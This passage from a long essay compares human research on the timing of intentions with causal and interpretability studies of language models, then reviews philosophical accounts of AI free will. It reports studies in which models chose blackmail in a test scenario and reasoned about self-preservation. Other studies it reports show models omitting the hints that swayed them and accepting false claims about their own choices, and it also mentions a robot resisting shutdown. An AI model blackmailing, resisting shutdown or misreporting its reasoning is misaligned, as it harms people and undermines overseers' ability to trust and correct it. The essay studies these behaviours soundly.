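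0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38

If the sentence made no difference, the importance would be 0.

One problem asked how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was initially on course to answer 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first binary digit is a zero. The model's chance of eventually being right fell steadily between sentences 6 and 12, then rose steeply in sentence 13, when it set out to convert the number to decimal first. Forced answers did not show this turning point at all.

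Across the problems, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps mattered more than sentences that did calculations. Once the model has chosen a method, the same calculations often follow however it words them. This pattern may not hold for easier problems, since the researchers picked ones that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong.

A sentence can also seem unimportant because the model makes the same point later, which is the same problem that backup circuits cause. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by resampling again whenever the deleted idea returns, until they have runs in which it never appears.

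In one test scenario, a model can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. Researchers removed sentences from the written reasoning of Qwen-32B, Qwen3-235B, Llama Nemotron Ultra and DeepSeek-R1 to see how this affected the decision. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the threat had more effect. This is good evidence that the written sentences about survival did not drive the decision, but a similar motive could still have been present in the network's activity without appearing in the text.

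The effect also depends on the replacement text. Handwritten sentences that Macar and colleagues inserted to discourage blackmail had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. A handwritten sentence, like an electrode's current, may put the system in a state it would not normally enter.

Sometimes no single sentence in a model's reasoning determines its answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of reasoning that never mentioned the hint. They then copied the first part of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model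 gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint in the original prompt had caused the decision by biasing many small steps, so there was no clear moment when the model decided.

Resampling a language model from the same point shows how often it would have acted differently, because the sample includes every sampled continuation, whatever the outcome. Researchers can't restart the woman at the table to see how often she would have waited instead. Resampling serves the same purpose as a control without movement, with the advantage that the runs are identical up to the point where they divide.

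### Single words that change the outcome

The dividing point can be a single token. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, took answers that GPT-3.5 had written to questions from seven tasks. At each token, they substituted other tokens that the model might plausibly have chosen and let it continue many times from each. The chance of an outcome before the draw is an average over the possible tokens:

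P(outcome) = Σ_w p(w) × P(outcome | w)

Suppose a model is working out who is the British head of state and has written "The current year is". It continues with "2024" 70% of the time and then nearly always, in 95% of runs, answers King Charles. Otherwise it continues with "2021", and answers King Charles in only 10% of runs. Before the draw, the chance of that answer is

(0.7 × 0.95) + (0.3 × 0.10) = 0.695

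When a language model draws its next token, the probability of a particular final answer may become either 0.95 or 0.10, depending on which token is drawn. Bigelow and colleagues call such a token a forking token, and found many examples. In one answer about an actress, the correct name was the most likely outcome for 33 tokens, and then at the next token nearly all the probability moved to a wrong name. Some forks were at punctuation marks, which seem unrelated to the answer.

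A random draw at a fork is the closest parallel in a language model to an action triggered by noise. But in the accumulator model, each random step is tiny and a movement depends on the sum of many steps, while a single draw at a fork can change the outcome. Noise in the brain affects when a person presses a button, whereas the draw affects which answer a model gives. Researchers can also replay or replace the draw, which nobody can do with the noise in a brain.

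A draw of "2021" can be an actual cause of a wrong answer under the "but for" test. The network's probabilities are also a cause, because the draw mattered only as long as the network gave both years a substantial probability.

A fork can occur without a random draw. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three mathematics problems on which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct always took its most probable token. In one, it wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, then left out the child whose birthday it was. When the researchers weakened the network's general preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma and reached the right answer. The bias towards common tokens, like the Sokoban network's slight bias towards "down", had determined the outcome without any noise. These three illustrations are not a systematic test, but they suggest that forks also occur in models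 newer than GPT-3.5.

### Several explanations for one network

Even a successful intervention may be consistent with more than one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, reports experiments with two ways of explaining a network's behaviour. One is to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. The other is to start with a possible algorithm and look for activity that corresponds to its steps. Both approaches gave several answers for the same network. Different parts could reproduce the behaviour, one part could have several interpretations, and different algorithms could pass the same causal tests.

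Suppose a network reports whether exactly one of two switches is on. It might check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Or it might check for "only the left" and for "only the right", and report yes if either is true. Both methods always give the same output. A researcher has to decide which patterns of activity count as the steps, and might find one set of patterns that fits the first method and another that fits the second.

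In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result. Under certain assumptions, a researcher can match any network to any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. A match then reveals more about the translation than about the network. Researchers can avoid this problem by allowing only simple translations, such as the weighted sums that most probes use, but they need a reason to think that the network stores its information so simply.

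One pragmatic reply, which Méloux and colleagues consider, is that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the network. Another is to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how faithfully an explanation fits a model is well defined. If they are right, researchers could reject many bad explanations, but two explanations could still fit equally well.

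The objection affects some findings more than others. Activating the "green" feature at the newline made Claude 3.5 Haiku end lines in "green", a result that holds whichever algorithm best describes the network. The claim that the model reasons backwards from the planned word is more vulnerable, because it depends on one set of features and on the researchers' labels for them. A replacement network with different features might lead to a different explanation of the same line.

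Researchers can test two explanations against each other by carrying out an intervention for which they predict different results. If the explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention, an interventionist would say that they make the same causal claims. They may still place the decision at different steps, but then no further fact about the network could show which step was the decision.

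## Reports of intention from people and from language models

When recordings and interventions leave the source of a decision uncertain, researchers can also ask the agent. People and language models can both answer questions about what they did and why. Libet relied on people's answers to time their urge to move.

An explanation of an action helps to locate the action's cause only if it depends on that cause. It should change when the cause changes and stay the same when only something else does. Researchers have tested whether explanations from people and language models meet this standard.

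### When people say they decided

In *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act*, Banks and Isham had people perform a simple action and played a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds afterwards, to make the action seem later than it was. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided to act. At every delay except 5 milliseconds, they reported deciding after their muscles had started the movement. In a second experiment, people watched their own hand on video, and delaying the video by 120 milliseconds made them report deciding 44 milliseconds later.

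The beep came after the movement, so it can't have changed when the decision happened. People must have inferred when they decided partly from when they seemed to move. If they averaged an internal estimate with the time shown in the video, the video had a weight of 44/120, or about 0.37.

In *Manipulating the experienced onset of intention after action execution* (2007), Lau and colleagues conclude that the felt time of an intention depends partly on brain activity after the action. They applied magnetic pulses over the pre-SMA after people had made a spontaneous movement. The pulses made people report an earlier intention and a later movement, and the effect was about as large when the pulse came 200 milliseconds after the movement as when it came immediately. Control studies indicated that the effect was limited in time and depended on which part of the brain the pulse reached. Because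 the two reports shifted in opposite directions, the pulse can't simply have made people read the clock too early or too late.

The intention itself may still come before the action, even if people work out its timing afterwards. The shift in the video experiment is also small compared with the roughly 350 milliseconds between the start of the readiness potential and the reported urge in Libet's experiment, so it would not reverse the order he found. But these experiments measure only how much interference changes a report, not how accurate the report was to begin with.

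### Separating the intention from the movement

Intentions and movements normally occur together, so it is hard to study reports of one without the other. *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* (2025) separated them in a 27-year-old man who could not move his hands because of a spinal cord injury. He had 96 electrodes implanted in the hand area of his primary motor cortex. When a program detected from his brain activity that he was trying to close his hand, a device stimulated his forearm muscles and the hand closed around a ball. A tone followed 300 milliseconds later.

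The researchers could remove any link in this chain. They removed the intention by closing his hand at moments he had not chosen, and the movement by leaving his muscles alone when the program detected an intention. In other trials, they left out the tone. He watched a clock like Libet's and reported the time of one event per trial. The table gives his reports relative to the moment the hand moved, or would have moved:

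| Condition | Reported intention | Reported movement |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and movement | 597 ms before | 526 ms before |
| Movement only | – | 355 ms before |
| Intention only | 796 ms before | – |

When the intention and the movement both occurred, he reported them only 71 milliseconds apart. He placed the intention about 200 milliseconds earlier when there was no movement, and the movement about 170 milliseconds later when there was no intention. Each event seems to shift the reported time of the other towards its own. The magnetic pulses in Lau and colleagues' experiment shifted reports in the same directions as removing the other event did, so they may have weakened this effect.

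On trials with an intention but no movement, average firing in his motor cortex rose 14 milliseconds after the reported intention, give or take about 120 milliseconds. Fried and colleagues had found that activity in the supplementary motor area and nearby regions changed well before the reported intention. The felt intention might therefore seem to come near the end of the process, when activity reaches the last part of the cortex before the spinal cord.

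The man's reports call for caution because he reported his movements about half a second before they happened. If his reports of intention were early by a similar amount, the firing started well before he felt the intention. The program's output also began to differ between intended and unintended movements 1.1 seconds before the hand moved, so the motor cortex carried some information about the movement before the average firing rose. In a separate analysis, the number of spikes before the movement correlated with the reported time of intention in 8 of 66 neurons, compared with about three expected by chance. The researchers stress that these results are correlations from one highly trained participant, and they don't claim that intentions originate in the motor cortex.

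### Interrupting people before they act

Asking people before they move avoids some of these problems, because the movement can't influence the answer. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) asked students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they liked. On about 39% of trials a tone interrupted them, and they had to hold still and then say whether they had been preparing to press when it sounded.

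In the 20 participants whose brain signals the researchers analysed, the readiness potential before the tone was no larger when people answered yes than when they answered no. The data were about 11 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. A difference would be expected if the readiness potential reflected awareness of preparing. A clear build-up appeared on trials in which people failed to stop and pressed the key within 200 milliseconds of the tone. When the researchers counted these trials as yes answers, a link between awareness and the readiness potential appeared, which may explain why some earlier studies found one.

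Gavenas and colleagues then simulated several ways people might arrive at their answers. In one simulation, an unconscious decision started the readiness potential, and people answered yes if it had begun. This predicted a difference that the recordings did not show. The stochastic accumulator matched the recordings best, provided that people answered according to whether activity rose or fell just after the tone. In that case, their answers would depend partly on activity that came after the question. But any of the models would fit if people based their answers on a different signal, which the researchers consider more likely. One candidate is a rhythm over the motor cortex that was weaker before yes answers, although the evidence for that difference was inconclusive.

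The students answered yes more often the longer they had waited, so they weren't just guessing. But they could have done this without any access to their own preparation. Someone who usually presses after four seconds, and notices that nearly four seconds have passed, can infer that she was probably about to press.

Huang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite result in their typing task. In 26 people, activity resembling the readiness potential was stronger before interruptions when they said they had been about to type a word. When interrupted a little over a second before the estimated start of the next word, people reported an intention about half the time. They also named the word, so the researchers knew which hand would have typed its first letter. Brain activity was already slightly lopsided in the direction expected for that hand. This is only modest evidence, but it allowed the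 researchers to check what people said they intended as well as whether they intended anything.

Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. A person who denies being about to type is probably still searching her memory for a word, so the stronger signal might reflect having found one. Someone who presses the same key on every trial doesn't have to search for a word, and may barely form an intention that she could notice.

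*Tuning into the brain* (2025) reanalyses five experiments and argues for a third possibility, that the readiness potential can contribute to a report of intention and sometimes trigger it. Noticing her stomach rumble may lead a person to say she is hungry. Similarly, someone asked to watch for an urge to move may notice a change in her state that accompanies the readiness potential, and call it an intention. A correlation between the signal and the report would then show where the report came from, but the action might have a different cause.

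Asking for a report can also change the signal. In an earlier study, also called *Probing for intentions* (2019), the readiness potential of 16 people was slightly smaller when they had to report their intentions than when they didn't. Experiments with and without reports may therefore measure slightly different processes.

### Defending a choice one did not make

The reasons people give for a choice can be as unreliable as their reports of its timing. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when everything they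 said later was counted.

Most people then explained the choice they had not made. Raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the person had chosen a blonde woman. These features can't have been the reasons for the original choice. Others described the face the person had actually picked, so some trace of the real choice remained. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

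*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) objects that people may notice a swap and keep quiet. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong picture eight times. They pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick, they picked out 115 of 135 swaps they had not mentioned. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, widened more after unmentioned swaps than after correct pictures. Of the ten people who never pointed out a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

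This seriously challenges the claim that people don't know what they chose. It may exaggerate how much they noticed, because someone who sees a picture she has just defended next to one she prefers can infer the swap afterwards, and a widened pupil doesn't prove that she was aware of the mismatch. But the objection doesn't undermine the finding that people made up reasons. Eight of the ten people who never objected said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. Whether or not people notice the swap, a fluent, detailed explanation is poor evidence that the reasons in it caused the choice.

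In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found a similar effect in 50 people who were paid to compare pairs of AI-written answers. They failed to report 91% of swaps. Nine never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, which supports the idea that some people notice and say nothing.

### Asking a language model what it chose

Wu then gave a version of the test to 15 language models. Each model compared two answers and explained its preference, and the user calmly replied as though the model had preferred the other answer. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33% of cases.

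On these figures most models did better than people, but the test is much easier for them because their first reply stays in the conversation and they can reread it. When the first reply gave only a letter, without an explanation, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its choice was still in the conversation. When the user described the models' choice correctly but pressed them to switch, they switched in a median of 91.4% of cases. A model that agrees it preferred an answer may therefore only be going along with the user, much as some people in the photograph experiments went along with the experimenter.

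Whether a model treats an earlier answer as its own can also depend, at least partly, on how the text labels it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick with an earlier answer when the answer was shown as its own. The tendency largely vanished when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. The tested model then switched answers in 33.2% of cases when it could see the earlier answer and 31.3% when it couldn't.

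A model can even report a choice it never made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. A person would presumably have one option in mind, and might pick a different one the next time. But every run of the model reached this point with the same text and therefore the same internal state, so a secret choice could not have differed between runs. When the researchers asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options, which means the model was in effect choosing when it answered.

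When the researchers instead wrote a particular choice into the text and labelled it secret, the model gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Models can therefore keep to a hidden choice if something has fixed it. A model that writes private reasoning before it answers could fix its own choice by naming an option there. Without such a step, a question about when the model made its secret choice has no correct answer, because it never made one.

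### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

With a language model, researchers can introduce a cause of its answer and check whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If adding the hint switched the model's answer to the hinted one, the hint passed the "but for" test for a cause. They then checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%.

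Some answers would have changed without the hint, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose that each question has four options, and that after a hint is added, 20 answers switch to the hinted option and 4 switch to one of the two remaining options. Chance then accounts for about two switches per option, so the hint probably caused 18 of the 20. Chen and colleagues made a correction of this kind, and the models still did not mention most of the hints that had influenced them.

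People fail a similar test. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned the pair's position, and they explained their choices by differences that did not exist.

Reasoning that leaves out a hint doesn't necessarily give a false cause, since it might contain good arguments for the hinted answer that also affected the result. If a hint biases many small steps, as in Macar and colleagues' experiment, there may be no single step where mentioning it would be natural. Some written reasoning comes too late to have caused the answer, such as the text that Datta and colleagues' models wrote after settling on one. That text can at most have kept the models from changing their answers.

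The hint tests therefore show that an influence may have been decisive even if the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. They are less informative about steps the model has to write down to reach the answer, such as the intermediate results of a long calculation. Changing one of those steps and rerunning the model is a better test of whether the step mattered than asking the model.

### Planting the evidence for an intention

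*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes Anthropic's introspection experiments, which changed the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. In one, the researchers wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident.

The researchers next repeated the conversation but added the pattern of activity for "bread" to the model's processing before the word appeared. The model's answers then described the word as intended more often, and sometimes included an invented reason for it. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word had much less effect, so general disruption doesn't explain the result. The text was the same with and without the added pattern, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activity.

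This is better evidence of introspection than a fluent explanation, but it doesn't show that the model can identify the cause of what it wrote. The researchers inserted the word "bread" themselves, so the planted pattern did not produce it, yet the model still claimed the word as its own. Its answer seems to have depended on whether its earlier activity matched the word. A match is usually a good sign of an intention, but it can be wrong. A person who had been thinking about bread when someone else typed the word on her keyboard might make the same mistake.

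The model could also be comparing the word with something simpler than an intention. If it only checks whether a word fits what came before, planting "bread" in its internal activity would make the word fit better, as an earlier mention of a bakery would. The check would then use internal activity without distinguishing what the model planned to write from what the conversation was about.

These abilities are also unreliable. In a related test, the researchers planted a concept in the model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. According to Wu, even the best models detect planted concepts only about 20% of the time.

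### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers test reports of intention in both people and language models by changing something and checking whether the report changes too, but they can't change the same things in both. In a model, they can add a chosen concept to its activity without changing the conversation's text. The nearest equivalent in people is stimulating the parietal cortex, which made patients report a wish to move, but surgeons could not choose the content of that wish nearly as precisely. Most experiments on people therefore change what happens around or after the action, such as a beep or a photograph. They mainly show that reports respond to things that did not cause the action.

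A more basic difference is that language models learn to describe intentions from text written by people. Children also learn the word "want" from others, but they reach for toys before they can say it, so they already have something for the word to describe. A model can learn to write "I meant to say that" in the right places whether or not any of its activity functions as an intention. Its fluency is therefore even weaker evidence of intention than a person's.

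Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that one pathway approximates the sum while another works out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrongly described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method people learn at school.

Planting a concept gets around part of this problem, because human descriptions of intention can't explain why the answer changes when the text stays the same. But training still determines what the model calls the activity it detects. Developers could presumably train two models to respond to the same internal pattern, one by saying it had meant the word and the other by saying the word had merely come up. Their reports would differ even though the word had the same cause in both.

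A more demanding test would use activity known to control what the model writes, such as the activity that represents a rhyme some models plan in advance. Researchers could replace the planned rhyme, ask the model which word it plans to write, and separately let it finish the poem. If the stated word and the written word both changed to match the replacement, the report would depend on a state that also causes the action. The researchers would have to rule out that the question had prompted the model to form a new plan. Gavenas and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they interrupted people with a tone.

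## When an artificial agent is the source of its decision

Suppose a language model passed that test, so that one internal state controlled both the word it wrote and the word it reported planning. Training by its developers would still have produced that state, and a user's prompt would have activated it. Can a decision with that history be the model's own?

### List's three conditions

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that an AI system has free will if it meets the same three conditions as a person:

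- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action to choose from.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

An adult signing a contract normally meets all three of List's conditions for free will, while a sleepwalker doesn't. None of the conditions requires consciousness, so List can allow free will in a computer that, according to integrated information theory, truly causes nothing.

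List tests for the conditions by asking whether people need to assume them to explain the system well. He adapts this test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that anything is an agent if people can usefully predict it by attributing beliefs and desires to it. List treats a successful explanation of this kind as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent, just as successful explanations that use gravity are evidence that gravity exists.

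On this view, a belief is a representation of how things are. A language model that gives different answers when a question is reworded may have no stable beliefs. As counterevidence, List cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found units in language models that reliably encode places and dates across different prompts.

List thinks that being an agent involves having alternative possibilities. He argues that if we use a self-driving car's goals to explain why it crossed a junction instead of stopping, we have to assume that it could have stopped. This is a weak test of whether the car had an alternative, because a goal can explain an action even when no alternative was available. John Locke described a man who happily stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. His wish to stay explains why he stays, even though he couldn't have left.

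Causal control, which relies on List and Menzies' definition of a difference-making cause, is easier to test by experiment. Bush and colleagues came close to testing it directly when they wrote new routes into the Sokoban network.

List would attribute free will to a system only where treating it as a chooser is clearly the better explanation, for instance because the system is too complex to explain any other way. A simple chess program seems to choose, since it scores every legal move and plays the best one, but one can explain it equally well as a rule that turns each position into the next. The same is true of a thermostat.

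This makes the verdict depend on the tools researchers have. If researchers could explain a language model completely in mechanical terms, the case for its free will would weaken even though the model hadn't changed. List could reply that a low-level explanation doesn't make a high-level one wrong, since a computer still runs a spreadsheet however well someone understands its circuits. But then it's less clear why the mechanical explanation should count against the chess program.

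### Choices in deterministic code

A language model that always picks the most probable token is deterministic, so its complete state allows only one next step. List replies that what is possible depends on the level at which a system is described.

Suppose a delivery robot with a low battery is halfway between two chargers. Its program sends it left if an internal counter is even and right if the counter is odd. The complete state of the machine determines which way it goes, but its goals and beliefs (it needs to charge, and both chargers are equally near) leave both options open. List argues that the description in terms of goals and beliefs is the one that matters, because agents, rather than circuits, make choices.

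He is right that a system can be deterministic in detail and open at a coarser level. The same is true of a tossed coin described only as "spinning in the air", so the other two conditions have to distinguish the robot from the coin. They do so only partly, because the robot's goal explains why it went to a charger but not why it went left, which depended on the counter. The woman at the table is in a similar position if noise determines when she presses.

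List doesn't require choices to be unpredictable. His friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still chooses it. An incompatibilist would answer that he has a real alternative only if he could order wine with his brain and surroundings in exactly the same state.

Frank Martela went further in 2025 and argued that agents built on language models already have "functional free will". According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, his cases included Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and fictional autonomous drones. Martela uses List's conditions but distinguishes functional from physical free will. List objects that the word "functional" makes this free will sound like a lesser kind. He holds that free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind to compare it with.

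That disagreement is mainly about what a word means. List's claim is also more cautious, since he sets out criteria without concluding that any current system meets them. A fictional drone can illustrate the criteria, but to get evidence about a real agent such as Voyager, researchers would have to change its goals or beliefs and see whether its actions change accordingly.

### What an agent intends

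Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a more exact way to identify an agent's reasons. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would lose its reason for the action once something else guaranteed that outcome. In symbols, an agent that takes action a intends outcome o if, for some alternative action a′,

U(a) ≤ U(a′ with o guaranteed)

where U is how good the result is for the agent, on average. If o is a set of outcomes, no smaller set may be enough.

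In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance is worth 10 to Bob and the fire costs him 2:

| Situation | Value of burning the garage | Value of leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 8 | 0 |
| Bob gets the insurance either way | 8 | 10 |
| Alice loses her car either way | 8 | 0 |

Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still start it if Alice were going to lose her car anyway. Her loss was therefore a side effect, even if he foresaw it.

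The rule about smaller sets deals with actions taken for several reasons. Suppose a donation costs Alice 3 and brings her three benefits worth 2 each: she helps people, impresses her friends and pays less tax. Donating is then worth 3 to her. If she could get one of the benefits without donating, keeping her money would be worth 2, so she would still donate. If she could get any two, keeping her money would be worth 4, so she wouldn't. Each benefit belongs to a pair that would be enough to change her choice, so she intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because it isn't part of any such pair.

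The definition also covers means to an end. For example, a robot may resist being switched off so that it can finish fetching coffee. It intends to stay on, because it would not need to resist if nobody were going to switch it off.

Ward and colleagues proved that when an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. A video recommender therefore doesn't intentionally cause a viewing that happens only because the user fell asleep with the app running.

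An AI system's model of the world is hard to examine, so the definition also has a behavioural version, in which a researcher guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. The two versions agree if the agent always does what is best for it and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

They applied this version of the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, changed course, so by the same test it had intended to get the coin.

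Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to make a user say "banana". The model dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana without prompting, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple. By the definition, it intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

A third example shows how the test can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused to translate them. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 might not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name might have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A better test would name C-4 in both prompts and change only whether the user says he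 already knows how to make it.

Even a thermostat seems to pass the behavioural test, since it leaves the heating off if the room is already warm. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and think it fits best when a system behaves like a rational agent. A system can also meet the definition wherever its intention came from. If GPT-4 wanted anything, it wanted the user to say "banana" because the researchers had told it to.

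### Six capacities and a proposed test

The neuroscientist Paul Verschure thinks that the origin of an agent's goals does matter. In two papers published in November 2026 in a Royal Society journal, he replaces free will with "Responsible Autonomy", which requires six capacities. Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, draws them from the history of philosophy and uses them to assess current AI. Science X's *Free will is not an illusion but a control achievement* illustrates them with a person who finds a wallet on her way to work:

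| Capacity | The person with the wallet | Verschure's view of current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Imagines the absent owner's worry | Shallow, because training fixes its representations |
| Endogenous drive | Considers her own need to be on time | Absent, because people supply its goals |
| Leeway | Thinks of several things she could do | Absent, because it samples at random from patterns in human data |
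| Normative self-governance | Holds back from keeping the money | Absent, because training imposes norms it can't revise |
| Diachronic integrity | Keeps to a lasting commitment to honesty | Only approximated by a longer memory |
| Experiential ownership | Recognises the choice as hers | Absent, because it doesn't check intentions and results against a model of itself |

Verschure calls this assessment diagnostic, not a benchmark result. Some of it is debatable, because the Sokoban network developed two possible paths and suppressed one without any random sampling. He grants that game-playing agents may partly have active decoupling and diachronic integrity, but denies them leeway because all their computation serves a reward that someone else specified. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise notes, correctly, that in reinforcement learning the standard of success comes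 from outside the agent. But an agent could generate many alternatives while pursuing a goal it did not set.

Evolution also supplied people with their basic drives. Verschure answers that a person's needs concern her own survival, whereas a trained system has nothing of its own to maintain. This difference is real, but it would take a further argument to show that only a being with something at stake can be the source of its decisions.

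The second paper, Verschure (2026), in *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, turns the capacities into quantities. Diachronic integrity, for example, is

T = (J / Jmax) × [(B₀ − B) / B₀] × K

Here J is the number of steps the agent thinks ahead before it commits, and Jmax is the most it could. B₀ and B measure how widely its thinking is spread over different plans at the start and the end, and K measures how coherent the thinking stays. An agent that uses 6 of 10 possible steps, narrows its spread from 0.8 to 0.2 and has a coherence of 0.9 scores

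0.6 × 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41

An agent that ends with its thinking spread as widely as at the start scores zero, however long it deliberates.

Researchers using Verschure's proposed test, the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA), start by assuming that a system has no autonomy. They change the mechanism thought to provide a capacity and check whether the predicted internal quantity changes before the behaviour does. The Brighter Side of News' *Free will is not an illusion* gives the example of a system that always obeys a rule. The system might weigh the rule against other considerations, or a separate filter might block any output that breaks it. Both designs could produce the same outputs, so researchers would have to find where the rule takes effect and intervene there. If they lack the access to do this, the capacity remains undetermined under ESRA.

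Researchers have tested very little of this so far. Verschure cites more than 370 studies, but they concern the older brain theory that his proposal builds on. Nobody has tested any system on all of ESRA or built an agent to his specification, and his example scores for people and machines are predictions. He has applied ESRA only from the outside, to AI security incidents in mid-2026. He concluded that the systems involved lacked drive, self-governance and ownership, and left the other three capacities undetermined.

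By his definition, any agent that pursues a supplied reward fails on drive, so that result was almost certain from the start. He plans a more informative experiment comparing an agent that has needs of its own with one that follows supplied rules. He predicts that the rule-following agent will behave just as well in simple situations but fail on drive, leeway and ownership. He says his theory is wrong if that agent fails on none of the six capacities or on all of them.

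### Prompts, training and manipulation

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that machines don't act on their own, because people start, supervise and manage what they do. List replies that a system can have free will while it is making choices, even if it needs a prompt to begin. He compares it to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant. A drone that guards a coastline for months might need very few instructions. This answers the objection about prompts, but the drone's goals still came from its training.

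People's goals have outside causes too. Noema's *The Nature Of Free Will In The Age Of AI* discusses Robert Sapolsky's book *Determined*, which traces human behaviour to factors such as hormones and childhood trauma. If outside causes prevented an agent from being the source of its decisions, people would not be the source of theirs either.

The manipulation argument tries to establish just that. Derk Pereboom imagines a man called Plum who kills someone for selfish reasons after thinking it over. In one version of the story, neuroscientists directly manipulate his brain to make him reason selfishly. In another, they programmed him that way at the start of his life. In a third, his community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist. In the last, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic universe. The argument runs:

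1. Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him, even though he weighs his reasons normally.
2. No difference between one version and the next is large enough to make him responsible.
3. So he is not responsible in the last version either.

Some compatibilists reject the first premise. Michael McKenna argues that if an ordinary man who reasons this way can be responsible, so can a manipulated man who reasons the same way. Others reject the second premise. Deery and Nahmias, for example, distinguish Danny from Manny, whom a goddess designed to keep the money.

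Verschure points out that this is no longer a thought experiment for machines, because engineers shape their systems' reasons every day. He thinks ESRA can detect a norm that overrides an agent's own, but doesn't know whether it could detect one that engineers installed so well that the agent treats it as its own. He proposes checking whether the norm still depends on the experiences that formed it, and whether the agent's own mistakes can change it. Such an experiment could show that two agents acquired and hold the same norm in different ways, but whether that difference affects their responsibility is a moral question.

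*Limits of Autonomy* (Bryson, 2026) defines artificial intelligence as intelligence that someone deliberately built, whereas nobody plans most of what genes and upbringing do to a person. By Deery and Nahmias's standard, this difference matters only to the extent that the action follows the designer's aim. The researchers who wanted GPT-4 to elicit the word "banana" could have rewritten their prompt if it had failed, so their decision is a strong candidate for the source of the action. Nobody wanted the CoinRun agent to run past the coin. Its training caused that habit, but the habit predicts what the agent does much better than the designers' intentions do.

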